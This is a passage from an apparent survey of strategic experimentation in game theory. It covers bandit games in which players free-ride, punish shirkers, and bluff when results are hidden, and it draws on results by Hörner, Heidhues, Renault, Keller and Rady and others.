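In the first case, one success at the efficient cutoff raises the belief well above 0.455, so a shirker who sees it would be willing to experiment alone. In the second, even two successes in a row would raise the belief only to 0.452, so a lone player would still play safe. The second case is closer to the noisy one because the evidence comes in many small pieces, none of which changes the belief much.

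The rates themselves matter, as well as their ratio. Suppose a good arm produces successes twice as often as a bad one. With five players and r = 1, efficiency is possible only if a good arm produces at least about 2.3 successes per unit of time. At lower rates learning is slower, so the group's cutoff is closer to the lone player's, and a success is more likely to raise the belief above the lone player's cutoff.

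Hörner and colleagues also prove that efficiency is impossible whenever λ1/λ0 is N or more, however often successes arrive. Five players therefore can't be efficient if a good arm produces successes five times as often as a bad one.

In practice, successes may differ in size, and large ones may be stronger evidence than small ones. Hörner and colleagues don't solve this case, but they expect efficiency to be possible only if no success, whatever its size, raises the belief from pN* to above p1*. If so, a research project with a small chance of a dramatic result would be harder to sustain than one that makes steady progress, even if almost all of the first project's results were modest.

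### Why larger groups can do better

Larger groups are often expected to free-ride more. But with inconclusive successes, Hörner and colleagues prove that the attainable cutoff falls as the group grows. In the example with rates 1 and 0.2, it eventually reaches the efficient cutoff:

| Players | Efficient cutoff | Attainable cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.385 | 0.449 |
| 5 | 0.270 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.184 | 0.209 |
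| 15 | 0.139 | 0.139 |

In every row, a lone player stops experimenting when the belief falls to 0.455. With 15 players, the efficient cutoff is so low that one success there raises the belief only to about 0.45. Nobody would experiment alone at that belief, so the threat to stop is credible even after good news. With 14 players, one success at the cutoff would still raise the belief to just above 0.455.

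Adding players also makes the punishment harsher, because a shirker loses the results of more people's experiments. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, by contrast, extra players mostly give each player more reason to wait.

### When one success settles the matter

If a bad arm never pays, a success raises the belief to 1 and everyone uses the risky arm from then on. W(j) and V1*(j) are both m1, so the players have no way to punish someone who shirked before the success. The equation for the attainable cutoff becomes

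λ1p̂·(m1 − s) = r·c(p̂),

which is the lone player's condition for stopping. The number of players has dropped out, and p̂ = p1*.

Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs*, prove that when everyone can see all results, experimentation stops at the lone player's threshold, even if a mediator helps the players coordinate. A 2012 version sets out the argument, which works backwards from the last experiment.

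Nobody experiments below the efficient cutoff. If anyone did, the players' average payoff would be less than s, and at least one of them would do better by playing safe forever. Each failure lowers the belief by a definite amount, so the players can fail only a limited number of times before they reach that cutoff, and someone must therefore carry out the last experiment.

Like the last player in a finite series of turns, he faces the same choice as a player acting alone, so he is willing to experiment only if the belief is at least p1*.

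Letting players choose at random doesn't change this. A player who might experiment below p1* would need to expect some benefit even if he failed, so someone else would have to be willing to experiment at a still lower belief. That player would need to expect yet another experiment after his own. Since these experiments can't continue below the efficient cutoff, no one experiments below p1* in the first place.

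The players can't stop for good above p1* either, because each would then prefer to continue alone. The total amount of experimentation is therefore almost fixed. Heidhues and colleagues show that two players who move at the same time do at most one more experiment in total than a lone player would. The extra one is possible because both may experiment in the final period. In the running example with one-second intervals, a lone player stops after 119 failures, so a pair does 119 or 120 experiments in total, when it should do 163.

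Renault and colleagues study a game in which two players take turns to move. They show that if the arm is bad, the players together carry out exactly as many experiments as a lone player would. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, including those that rest on threats a player wouldn't want to carry out, so even empty threats can't make the players experiment more.

Who experiments, and when, can still differ between equilibria. If one experiment is left and doing it lowers a player's current payoff, Renault and colleagues find one equilibrium in which player 1 does it and another in which player 2 does. In a third, each player randomises, hoping the other will go first. This wastes time, but the players still do the same number of experiments.

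These results also rule out the equilibria with endless turns, which Hörner and colleagues regard as a quirk of continuous time.

### What punishment still achieves

Punishment can make the players experiment faster when successes are conclusive, although it can't increase the total amount of experimentation. Suppose the belief in the running example is 0.3 and a pair plans to use the risky arm full time until the belief falls to 0.2326. Each player can expect 1,297 from then on, compared with 1,243 if he were left to experiment alone. By shirking for one second he saves 2.5 and risks losing about 53. Under Markov strategies he would shirk at this belief, because his partner couldn't respond to the shirking.

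The threat fails only near the end, just above 0.2326, where the pair have little left to gain from their plan and a player loses little by letting his partner do the last of the work. If that made the last second of experimenting impossible to enforce, the players might have no way to enforce the second before it, and cooperation could unravel from the end.

Hörner and colleagues show that at beliefs close to p1*, the game with a fixed interval Δ has two symmetric equilibria in which the players randomise, and one of them is better for everyone. The players can move to the better one if nobody has shirked and to the worse one otherwise. The difference between the two is enough to support full-speed experimentation at higher beliefs. The range of beliefs where players have to randomise shrinks with Δ, so it has no effect on payoffs in the limit.

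So in the best equilibrium, everyone experiments full time until the belief reaches the lone player's cutoff. In the running example, a pair reaches it in 60 seconds and a trio in 40. Hoelzemann and Klein calculated the expected payoffs in the table, except those for the symmetric equilibrium. The figures in brackets are shares of the social value of shared information.

| | Two players | Three players |
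|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 1,621.01 (0%) | 1,621.01 (0%) |
| Symmetric Markov equilibrium | 1,667 (49%) | 1,681 (39%) |
| Taking turns, finitely many times | 1,687.91 to 1,690.68 (71–74%) | 1,714.49 to 1,721.46 (61–65%) |
| Best equilibrium with punishment | 1,699.00 (83%) | 1,734.90 (74%) |
| Planner | 1,714.81 (100%) | 1,774.59 (100%) |

The gain from punishment is much larger relative to the symmetric equilibrium than relative to turn-taking. Hoelzemann and Klein put the difference between the best equilibrium and turn-taking at roughly 10 per player in a pair and 15 in a trio, in games worth about 1,700. Players who can agree on whose turn it is therefore gain little from threats. But the best equilibrium requires less of them, since each player does what he would do alone and nobody has to swap roles.

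The share captured falls as the group grows, whereas it rose with inconclusive successes. In the best equilibrium, ten players would capture 56% and a very large group about 43%. A group of any size gives up after the same 119 player-seconds without a success, so adding players only makes it finish sooner.

The same pattern can appear when firms also affect one another's profits. Hörner and colleagues apply their results to Besanko and Wu's model of research and development, in which firms learn from each other and compete in the product market. If firms benefit overall from their rivals' research, and so are tempted to free-ride, then in the best strongly symmetric equilibrium they all work at full effort and stop at the same cutoff as in the symmetric Markov equilibrium.

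### Breakdowns

The theorem doesn't cover games in which events are bad news, such as Keller and Rady's game with machines that may break down. Hörner and colleagues conjecture that players can achieve efficiency in these games too, even if a single breakdown is conclusive.

In the two-player example with breakdowns, an efficient pair tries the new machine at beliefs above 0.5 and a lone player only above 0.6. Suppose the belief is 0.55 and player 2 goes back to the old machine for one short interval while player 1 tries the new one. If player 1's machine breaks down, both players learn that the new machine is bad. If it doesn't, the belief rises only slightly and stays below 0.6. Either way, neither player wants to try the new machine alone, so player 1 can respond to the shirking by stopping for good.

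Player 2 would then use the old machine for ever, at a cost of 2 per unit of time. If both players keep to the efficient plan, each expects a cost of 1.8, so he has no reason to shirk. The efficient plan has the lower expected cost at every belief between 0.5 and 0.6, although the gain disappears as the belief approaches 0.5.

Players punish by no longer using the risky arm. A conclusive success prevents this because everyone then wants to use the arm, but a conclusive breakdown does not, since everyone then wants to stop. The general case, in which a good risky arm can also break down, is harder to prove because the players' expected costs have no explicit formula.

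## The length of time intervals and the discount rate

In the last two sections, players deter shirking by stopping at their next decision. If they could change arms at any moment, there would be no next decision, and even a simple threat might not determine what happens.

Suppose two players in continuous time both follow the rule "use the risky arm if nobody has played safe before now, and otherwise play safe". They might both use the risky arm forever. But they could also both switch to the safe arm immediately after 10 seconds. At 10 seconds nobody has played safe yet, so the rule tells both to use the risky arm. At any later moment, such as 10.01 seconds, both have already played safe, so the rule tells them to continue. They never break the rule, because there is no first moment after 10 seconds at which they start playing safe. They could switch after any other length of time in the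 same way, so the rule allows infinitely many outcomes.

Other rules are impossible to follow. Suppose a player starts on the risky arm, and at each later moment he must play safe if he has never done so before and use the risky arm if he has. If he never plays safe, he breaks the rule. If he first plays safe after one second, he also breaks it, because he should have done so after half a second.

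Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2008), in *Trees and extensive forms*, work out which games give exactly one outcome for every combination of pure strategies. They find that decision problems in continuous time do not, since a combination of strategies can give no outcome or more than one. Markov strategies avoid both problems because a player's action depends only on the current belief.

### What a decision interval repairs

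With a fixed interval Δ, players make only finitely many decisions before any given date. Each decision has a next one, so everyone can see a deviation before choosing again, and the players' strategies and the random results together determine a single path of play. Hörner and colleagues describe their set-up as the simplest version of Bergin and MacLeod's 1993 approach, in which a player's action has some inertia.

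The interval also rules out the endless turns that let players experiment below the lone player's cutoff, because those turns have to become shorter and shorter. If players in the running example can change arms only every 0.1 seconds, the turns can't keep shrinking, and someone has to take the last one. At a belief of 0.2, a player's own net loss from experimenting is 1.4 per second, so he would lose at least 0.14 by taking the last turn, and he refuses. The player before him then has no reason to take his own turn, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier turn.

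A loss of 0.14 is tiny in a game worth more than 1,200, and players who ignored such small amounts could keep taking turns. This matters for relating discrete-time models to continuous-time ones. Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treat continuous time as "discrete time, but with a grid that is infinitely fine". They prove that any perfect equilibrium of their continuous-time game has a close counterpart on every sufficiently fine grid. But the counterpart is only an approximate equilibrium, in which a player might still gain a little by deviating. In the experimentation game, small gains of this kind determine when the players stop.

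Hörner and colleagues found the discrete-time analysis hard to avoid. Their continuous-time equations for the best and worst payoffs can be solved just as easily with any belief as the attainable cutoff p̂, so they could identify the correct value only by analyzing the game with intervals.

When players can't see each other's results, intervals also limit how they can signal through their choice of arm. Renault and colleagues point out that in continuous time, a player could send the others a coded message by switching arms back and forth almost instantly, without losing any payoff.

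### Two kinds of patience

The per-period discount factor δ = exp(−rΔ) is close to one if the discount rate r is low or the interval Δ is short. In an ordinary repeated game, these two cases are equivalent because the players face the same choices in each period, regardless of its length. In the experimentation game, a shorter interval also produces less information.

With conclusive news, a good arm produces at least one success in an interval with probability 1 − exp(−λ1Δ). In the notation used here, Renault and colleagues' formula for the lone player's cutoff becomes

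(1 − δ)s / {(1 − δ)s + [1 − δ·exp(−λ1Δ)]·(m1 − s)}.

The table starts with the running example, which has a 10-second interval. It then shows two ways to raise δ to the same value, by making the interval ten times shorter or by making the discount rate ten times lower.

| | Starting point | Shorter interval | Lower discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval Δ (seconds) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Average length of the game, 1/r (seconds) | 120 | 120 | 1,200 |
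| Discount factor δ | 0.920 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Value to each player of learning that the arm is good | 1,800 | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Saving from shirking for one interval at a belief of 0.3 | 24 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Lone player's cutoff | 0.241 | 0.233 | 0.051 |
| Efficient cutoff for a pair | 0.173 | 0.165 | 0.027 |

A shorter interval reduces what a player can save before the others respond, but it doesn't change the value of information. The cutoffs fall slightly because a player no longer has to commit for 10 seconds at a time. With an interval close to zero, they would fall only to 0.2326 and 0.1639, their values in the continuous-time model. A lower discount rate makes information worth ten times more, while shirking for one interval saves about as much as before. Players should therefore experiment for much longer, and they have more to lose if the others stop.

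When the players learn from noisy income, short intervals are enough for them to come close to efficiency at any fixed discount rate. When they learn only from lump sums, short intervals are not enough, because just above the cutoff a player's saving and the chance of a success shrink together. The discount rate then determines how well the threat works. In the five-player example with inconclusive successes (λ1 = 1 and λ0 = 0.2), the cutoffs as Δ shrinks to zero are:

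| Discount rate r | Lone player's cutoff | Attainable cutoff | Efficient cutoff | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.053 | 0.052 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.399 | 0.270 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.507 | less than 1% |

At r = 0.1, one success at the attainable cutoff raises the belief to about 0.22. A lone player would experiment at that belief but gain very little, because it is so close to his own cutoff. A shirker therefore loses almost all the gains from experimentation if the others stop, even after a success. At r = 10, a success raises the belief to 0.87. The risky arm then has a higher expected immediate payoff than the safe one, and such an impatient player hardly cares about the information he would lose if the others stopped.

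The condition for exact efficiency from the previous section shows what happens at the extremes. It requires λ1/λ0 to be no more than

μ1(μN + 1) / [(μ1 + 1)μN].

When r is close to zero, μ1 and μN are both small and μ1 is about N times μN, so this limit approaches N. Very patient players can therefore be efficient if a good arm produces successes less than N times as often as a bad one. Hörner and colleagues note that, for given success rates, a large enough group of patient players always meets this condition. As r goes to infinity, μ1 and μN also grow and this limit approaches one. No informative success meets the condition then, and players who ignore the future don't respond to threats about it.

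When news is conclusive and everyone can see all results, Renault and colleagues' two players experiment no more on a bad arm than a lone player would, whatever the discount factor. But as players become more patient, the shortfall becomes a smaller share of the efficient amount. In the running example, a pair stops 44 player-seconds short of the efficient 163. If the game lasts 1,200 seconds on average, the pair stops 65 player-seconds short of the efficient 362. As r approaches zero, the shortfall never exceeds 69 player-seconds, while the efficient amount grows without limit.

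### When intervals are not short

The efficiency results apply as the interval length Δ approaches zero. Hörner and colleagues warn that with a longer interval there is no sharp distinction between noisy income, which moves the belief in small steps, and successes, which make it jump.

One computed example with noisy income has five players and a longer interval, Δ = 0.1, with r = 1, s = 2, m1 = 2.5, m0 = 1.5 and σ = 1. In continuous time, a lone player would stop at a belief of 0.333 and an efficient group at 0.190. If one of the five shirks at a belief of 0.190, the other four can easily produce enough good news in a single interval to double the odds, which would raise the belief to 0.32, almost enough for a lone player to continue. With an interval of 0.001, a typical rise in the odds would be only about 6%.

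The computed equilibria have the same structure as the short-interval limit. The players can sustain only the safe arm at low beliefs, only the risky arm at high beliefs, and either arm in between. But the best payoff now jumps at the lower boundary of the middle range, and the worst payoff at the upper boundary.

At beliefs just above 0.333, the worst equilibrium payoff is lower than V1*, the payoff of a lone player who can change arms at any moment. This is possible because a lone player who must keep to an arm for 0.1 units of time would still play safe and earn 2, while one who could change arms at any moment would already experiment and expect slightly more. The harshest punishment can therefore be more severe with this interval than in the limit, so shortening the interval doesn't strengthen every threat. Hörner and colleagues found the same pattern after adding conclusive lump sums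 to the noisy income.

Hörner and colleagues also call their way of dividing time natural but ad hoc. Their players all decide at the same equally spaced moments, while payoffs and information arrive continuously. Work on other games has shown that discrete models don't always approach the continuous-time solution as the interval shrinks, and that the result can depend on how the model divides time. They therefore can't rule out that dividing time differently would change the attainable cutoff.

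### Players who do not discount at all

If the discount rate r is zero, a player can't compare total payoffs, because the game lasts for ever and the totals are infinite. He could compare long-run averages, but a loss that eventually ends doesn't affect them, so he wouldn't care how long he took to learn.

Bolton and Harris (2000) solved this problem for noisy income, and *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2019) extended the approach to other kinds of news. The players minimise their total shortfall relative to someone who knows the arm's quality. At belief p, that person's expected payoff is p·m1 + (1 − p)s per unit of time. The players also receive a free background signal, which is like watching an outsider who spends a small share k0 of his time on a risky arm of the same quality. This signal keeps the total shortfall finite because the players eventually learn the arm's quality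 even if they all play safe.

Let J again be the amount of experimenting that the others do, and let k be the share of his own time that a player spends on the risky arm. His shortfall per unit of time is p(m1 − s) + k·c(p), and information arrives at a speed proportional to k0 + J + k. Since he doesn't mind when the information arrives, he wants the smallest possible shortfall per unit of information:

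[p(m1 − s) + k·c(p)] / (k0 + J + k).

This falls as k rises if

p(m1 − s) / c(p) > k0 + J,

and in that case he uses the risky arm full time. If the inequality is reversed, he plays safe. Bolton and Harris call the left side the incentive to experiment. Apart from the others' experimenting and the background signal, a player needs to know only three payoffs: that of the safe arm, the risky arm's average at the current belief, and what someone who knew the arm's quality would expect to earn. His decision doesn't depend on his future payoffs or on how the news arrives.

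In the running example with k0 = 0.1, two players in the symmetric Markov equilibrium experiment full time until their belief falls to 0.259. They then divide their time between the arms and stop experimenting at 0.057. Three players start dividing their time earlier, at 0.311, but stop at the same belief as two. A planner would keep two players on the risky arm full time until the belief fell to 0.031. Even players with unlimited patience free-ride on each other and on the background signal if they use Markov strategies.

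This game has no encouragement effect. A pioneer who brings the others back to the risky arm gets their information sooner, but a player who doesn't discount gains nothing from getting it sooner.

The simple rule allows Keller and Rady to study cases that are hard to handle with discounting, including arms with more than two possible qualities and arms whose lump sums can be good or bad news. In one example, a good arm pays −10, −5, 5 or 10 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, and a bad arm pays the same amounts with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. A bad arm is three times as likely as a good one to pay 10, so receiving the largest possible gain may cause the players to stop experimenting.

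But this simplification breaks down easily. With discounting, a player's best choice again depends on the value of his future payoffs. With decision intervals, information no longer increases in proportion to the number of experimenters. In a 10-second interval of the running example, one player has a 9.5% chance of a success on a good arm, but two players together have an 18.1% chance, which is less than double. And without the background signal, if the arm is bad and news is conclusive, the players reduce their experimenting so quickly that they learn too slowly, and their small losses add up to an infinite total shortfall.

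### Folk theorems for games with unknown payoffs

Very patient players can do much better in many repeated games if they respond to each other's past actions. Folk theorems show that players who are patient enough can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than he could guarantee himself. Several authors have extended these theorems to games in which the players don't initially know the payoffs.

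In *A Partial Folk Theorem for Games with Unknown Payoff Distributions*, Wiseman (2005) considers players who see each other's actions and share all information about the payoffs, which are drawn at random at the start. Each possible set of payoffs can be assigned any target that is feasible and gives each player at least what he could guarantee himself. Wiseman proves that sufficiently patient players then have an equilibrium in which they experiment, learn which set is the true one and come close to its target. In *A partial folk theorem for games with private learning*, Wiseman (2012) gets a similar result when each player sees only his own payoff and there is also a noisy public signal, or when the players receive very closely correlated private signals.

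A patient player in these games loses little by experimenting, even when it lowers his current payoff, because learning takes up a small part of a long future. If he refuses, the others can lower his payoff for much longer than the experiment would have lasted.

*Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) gives a simple example in which two players face one of two prisoner's dilemmas. In each dilemma, both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both defect, but the action that counts as cooperation in one counts as defection in the other. Whatever the players do in the first round, they learn which dilemma they face. They then play the cooperative action for that dilemma, and respond to a deviation by defecting.

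Their general theorem covers players who see only noisy signals of each other's actions and don't know how the signals relate to the actions. It requires signals that can reveal the true situation even if one player deviates. It also requires enough variety in the feasible payoffs for the group to reward or punish each player separately.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto consider a partnership in which nobody knows how productive player 2's effort is. If his effort is less productive, the results when he works look like those of a more productive partner who sometimes shirks. Any plan that punishes the more productive partner for shirking therefore also punishes the less productive one for working. Because their equilibria must hold however productive he is, they can fall short of efficiency no matter how patient the players are.

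*Stochastic games with hidden states* (Yamamoto, 2019) allows the unknown situation to change over time. One example is a group of fishermen who can't count the fish in a gulf. Its theorem requires that, for very patient players, neither the feasible payoffs nor the payoff a player can guarantee himself depends on the initial belief. A deviation then can't permanently change the available rewards and punishments.

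In Yamamoto's construction, a public random draw after each period continues the punishment with probability q and otherwise ends it. The punished player therefore faces the same problem as in an endless punishment with discount factor qδ. Yamamoto first chooses q close to one, so that the punishment lasts long enough to harm the punished player, and then considers values of δ even closer to one. The other players then care more about what follows the punishment than about their losses during it, so a small reward afterwards is enough to make them carry it out.

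### Why these theorems do not cover the shared arm

Hörner and colleagues point out that no existing folk theorem applies to their game, because the starting belief can have a permanent effect. If everyone plays safe at a belief of 0.2, nobody learns and the belief stays at 0.2. In Fudenberg and Yamamoto's example, by contrast, players learn the truth whatever they do.

The quality of the arm is also permanent. Yamamoto shows that the feasible payoffs must depend on the starting point if a game has two permanent situations with different payoffs. In the running example, a player can earn 25 per second if the arm is good and at most 10 if it is bad, so a very patient player expects 17.5 from a starting belief of 0.5 but only 11.5 from 0.1.

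The shared arm also fails the requirement that players can reward and punish each other separately. Once the players know that the arm is good, each can guarantee himself 25 per second, which is also the most he can earn. If they know that it is bad, each can guarantee himself 10 per second, which is again the most he can earn. The others can't make him better or worse off in either case.

Even if a folk theorem did apply, it would guarantee very little, because a very patient player gets close to the only possible target (25 if the arm is good and 10 if it is bad) on his own. In a game that lasts 120 seconds on average, a player in an efficient pair expects 0.78 per second more than a lone player. If the average is 1,200 seconds, the difference falls to 0.52 per second, and it approaches zero as r does. Over the whole game, however, the difference grows from 94 to about 629, so the players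 still have good reason to share the experimentation.

A risky arm whose quality occasionally changed at random would be closer to Yamamoto's setting. Old evidence would go out of date, so the starting belief would gradually matter less. The players could never finish learning, and even very patient ones would keep depending on each other's experiments.

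## When outcomes or actions are hidden

The threats in the last three sections require players to see which arm everyone uses and what everyone earns from it. Often they can see only one of these. Fishermen can count the boats still out at night but not the fish in their nets. Co-authors see each other's results but not the hours behind them. In several of the models below, players experiment more when actions or outcomes are hidden, even though hiding either one makes it harder to respond to a shirker.

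### Learning from a partner's persistence

Suppose the two players in the running example can see each other's choice of arm but not each other's payoffs. Player 2 plans to experiment for 60 seconds and then stop unless he has had a success. Player 1 learns nothing by watching him during those 60 seconds, because player 2 would use the risky arm whether or not he had had a success. If player 1 has had no success of his own, his belief that the arm is good has fallen to 0.354 by the end of the minute. He then learns the result of player 2's whole minute of experimentation at once, because player 2 either continues, which proves that the arm is good, or stops, which lowers player 1's belief to 0.23.

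This is easy to work out only because player 1 knows player 2's plan. Usually that plan depends on what player 2 infers from player 1's persistence, which in turn depends on what player 1 infers from player 2's. Early work simplified the problem by assuming that a player who stops experimenting can never start again.

Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2004), in *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems*, made this assumption for players whose payoffs are noisy, so that no single payoff reveals whether the arm is good. In every equilibrium, a player compares the belief he would hold from his own payoffs alone with a cutoff, and quits if the belief is lower. With two players, the cutoff falls towards zero the longer the other one stays, so a player whose partner has stayed for a long time leaves only after very bad results of his own. Everyone still eventually leaves a bad arm, because if the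 players were going to stay for ever whatever they saw, staying would no longer be informative, and each would go back to relying on his own poor results.

In a very large group, hidden payoffs delay learning only briefly. Some players leave after the first payoff, and a smaller share leaves if the arm is good. The rest infer the arm's quality from the number of departures and act on it. The only other loss is that the first players to leave may have abandoned a good arm.

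Nobody in this game can free-ride, because a player who leaves can't come back and use what he learns. Heidhues and colleagues point out that a player who can't return faces the same choice as the planner. He can pay for one experiment and learn from two, or leave and do neither. In the running example, a pair that saw all results would therefore continue to the efficient cutoff of 0.1639.

If the players see only each other's exits, they leave earlier. Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille (2010), in *On Games of Strategic Experimentation*, show that each then quits at the same belief as a lone player, 0.2326 in the running example. A player about to leave would stay a little longer only for news that might change his mind. The news he can get from his partner in the next moment is that the partner has left too, which would only confirm his decision. They note that Murto and Välimäki, who study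 how well large groups pool information through their exits, argue that a similar property holds in their own model when decisions are frequent.

In the symmetric equilibrium, the players also choose their exit times at random. If player 2 were certain to leave after exactly 60 seconds without a success, player 1 would never leave at 59 seconds, because by waiting one more second he would learn the result of player 2's full minute of experimenting.

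### When players can talk

Heidhues and colleagues let players switch back and forth between the arms and send each other free, unverifiable messages. Their example is two diners with the same tastes who wonder whether to try a new dish. Each can try it, watch whether the other orders it again, or ask.

Players can believe each other's reports when one success proves the risky arm good. A player who has had a success will use the risky arm forever and has nothing more to learn, so he loses nothing by reporting it. A player who has failed could claim a success, but his partner would then use the risky arm forever and stop reporting, so the liar could no longer learn from him. Players who report honestly after every experiment can therefore reproduce any equilibrium of the game with visible results.

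Players can do better by reporting their results later. In the running example, it is efficient for two players to experiment for 81 seconds each, but when all results are visible they stop about 22 seconds per player too soon. If they instead say nothing for 81 seconds and then tell each other whether they have had a success, a player without one knows only about his own failures until then, so his belief falls half as fast as it would if he saw both players' results. After 81 seconds it is 0.307, high enough that even a lone player would continue. If both then report failure, the belief drops to 0.1639 and they stop at the efficient point.

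The delay does not lower payoffs, because a player who heard of his partner's success after 20 seconds would use the risky arm from then on, and he is using it anyway.

A player might still be tempted to shirk shortly before the reports, since his partner has done nearly all of his experimenting by then. In the first version of Heidhues and colleagues' equilibrium, a shirker gets no report. His partner takes the switch to the safe arm as a sign that the shirker has had a success, so the partner uses the risky arm forever and stays silent. By shirking in the last second before the reports, a player would save 2.3 and lose about 256, because the report is worth 308 to him and carrying on alone is worth 51.

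The partner's reaction is strange, since a player who had found the arm to be good would be the least likely to switch to the safe one. Heidhues and colleagues accept that this may not convince everyone, and give a second version in which a partner who sees a switch to the safe arm assumes that all the shirker's experiments have failed. In this version, the efficient plan for two players who act alike is still an equilibrium if they are optimistic enough at the start. In the running example, a pair that starts with a belief of at least 0.69 finishes its experiments with each player's own belief still above the myopic cutoff of 0.4, so playing safe would reduce both a player's current income and what he learns.

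With short decision intervals, the first version works for any starting belief and number of players. So when a single success is conclusive, players who hide their results for a while can experiment the efficient amount, which no threat could make them do when they saw everything.

### Pretending to have succeeded

Without messages, a player can report only through his choice of arm, and a false report lowers his payoff. Renault and colleagues study this case for two players who take turns and can switch arms freely.

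Suppose the safe arm yields 1 per turn. A good risky arm yields 4 on half of its tries, so its mean payoff is m1 = 2, and a bad one never yields anything. In each period player 1 moves and then player 2 moves, and the discount factor is 0.5 per period. A player who learns that the arm is good gains 1 over the safe arm in every later period, which is worth 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 1 today. If the player believes the arm is good with probability p, one try gives up 1 − 2p in expected current payoff and succeeds with probability p/2, so a lone player stops when p falls below 0.4.

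Suppose the starting belief is 0.56. If the results are visible, the players make one attempt. A failure lowers the belief to 0.389, and both stop.

Now hide the results, and suppose the players follow the same plan. Player 1 tries the arm once and goes back to the safe arm if he fails. Player 2 will then take a second try by player 1 as proof that the first one succeeded. This gives player 1 a reason to try again after a failure:

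- The second try costs him 0.222 in current income.
- It succeeds with probability 0.194, which is worth 0.194 to him.
- It convinces player 2, who tries the arm as well. With probability 0.097, player 1 fails and player 2 succeeds. Player 1 finds this out a period later, when he returns to the safe arm and player 2 doesn't, so it is worth half as much, or 0.049.

The benefits add up to 0.243, so bluffing is worthwhile. Player 2 would then be wrong to treat a second try as proof, so the plan with one experiment isn't an equilibrium. Any equilibrium without randomising must have at least two experiments.

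When players can see each other's results and one success proves that the risky option is good, no one experiments to encourage a partner, because the success that would bring the partner back also leaves nothing to learn. A player whose results are hidden can fail and still bring his partner back to experimenting by acting as if he had succeeded. He then has a reason to do so, because he doesn't yet know whether the option is good.

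The bluff breaks even at a belief of 0.381, which Renault and colleagues call the encouragement cutoff. If q is the probability that one try on a good arm succeeds, the cutoff is

pE = (1 − δ)s / {(1 − δ)s + (m1 − s)·[1 − δ + qδ(1 + δ − qδ)]}.

pE is the belief at which a player would pay for one experiment to get the results of two, with the second result arriving late. A planner also weighs the cost of one experiment against more than one player's benefit, so the two cutoffs are close. The planner's cutoff is always below pE, but two failures starting from pE always take the belief below the planner's cutoff. In the example, the planner stops at a belief of 0.312.

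### One equilibrium worked through

When the starting belief is 0.48, the example has an equilibrium in which each player tries the risky arm once and then plays safe unless he has had a success or is convinced that his partner has.

Player 1 is willing to go first because 0.48 is above the lone player's cutoff. If player 1 succeeded, player 1's next move will reveal it whatever player 2 does now, so player 2's own try matters only if player 1 failed. Player 2 loses 0.04 by trying the arm, but there is a 12% chance that the arm is good, player 1 failed and player 2 succeeds. That chance is worth 0.12, so he tries the arm.

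If player 1's try failed, his belief is 0.316. He can play safe and see what player 2 does next, which is worth 0.158 to him. If he bluffs, he gives up 0.368 in current income and delays finding out about player 2's first try, because player 2 will now use the risky arm even if that try failed. Bluffing would lose him 0.151 overall, so he plays safe.

When results are hidden, the players make two attempts on a bad arm, as a planner would, instead of the one they make when results are visible. From a starting belief of 0.46, they still make two but the planner would make only one, so they experiment too much.

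The players experiment more when results are hidden, but they gain less in total. When results are visible and the belief starts at 0.48, in one equilibrium player 1 makes the only attempt. He gains 0.20 compared with always playing safe, and player 2 gains 0.48 because he can use the arm as soon as he sees a success. With hidden results, player 1 gains 0.26 and player 2 only 0.32. The second experiment adds less than the players lose by waiting to learn the result of the first.

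### How much they experiment in general

Renault and colleagues prove that, if the arm is bad, players run at least as many experiments in every Nash equilibrium with hidden results as they do with visible results. A player who can't see that his partner's experiments failed must allow that they might have succeeded, so he is never more pessimistic than if he had seen the failures.

The players can't go on encouraging each other forever, each taking the other's persistence as evidence that the risky option is good and his own failures as bad luck. If player 2 were sure to continue whatever his results, player 1 would learn nothing from seeing him continue. Player 1's own failures would then lower his belief until he stopped.

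Renault and colleagues have to exclude some implausible equilibria before they can say more. In one Nash equilibrium, each player experiments as often as he would alone, and both then reveal their results by carrying on or stopping. If a player stops early, his partner responds by using the risky arm for ever, so the player never learns the partner's results. As in the first version of the game with messages, the partner may respond this way because he believes the player switched to the safe arm after finding the risky one to be good. The same threat can keep the players experimenting for extra rounds, and for some parameters they make almost 2.3 times as many experiments as a planner would.

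The refinement rules out these beliefs. In what Renault and colleagues call a reasonable equilibrium, a player who sees his partner play safe concludes that all the partner's experiments so far have failed. He doesn't take the partner's return to the risky arm in the next period, on its own, as evidence of success.

Suppose the starting belief is above the lone player's cutoff and the arm is bad. If the planner would run N** experiments, every reasonable equilibrium without randomising has between N** − 2 and 2N** experiments. The lower limit holds because of the bluff, since if all experimenting stopped while beliefs were above pE, the last player to experiment would try once more to draw the other in. The upper limit holds because nobody experiments at a belief below pE, and each of the two players' own failures take him below it after at most N** tries. For some parameters the total is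 arbitrarily close to 2N**.

The result is less general than it looks because many games have no reasonable equilibrium without randomising. For example, if a good arm pays 10 on one try in five and δ is 0.9, no such equilibrium exists for starting beliefs between 0.263 and 0.291. If player 1 always stopped after one failure, a second try would convince player 2 that the first had succeeded, so player 1 would bluff by trying again after a failure. If he always tried twice, the second try would convince nobody, so he would stop after one failure. He therefore has to randomise between stopping and trying again, and player 2 has to be unsure whether to believe him. With very patient players, this nearly always happens for some starting beliefs, unless a good arm succeeds on almost every try. When the players randomise, they sometimes stop at beliefs above pE, and Renault and colleagues have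 no general bounds for that case.

### Hidden effort on a joint project

Co-authors are in the opposite position. They all know at once when one of them solves the problem, but they don't know how hard the others have been working. A player therefore can't punish others for shirking or pretend to have succeeded.

*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) analyses joint projects in which partners cannot see each other's effort. The first breakthrough ends the project and is worth the same to every partner, but each bears the cost of their own effort. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that partners in the symmetric equilibrium work harder than they would if they could see each other's effort and responded only to their current beliefs.

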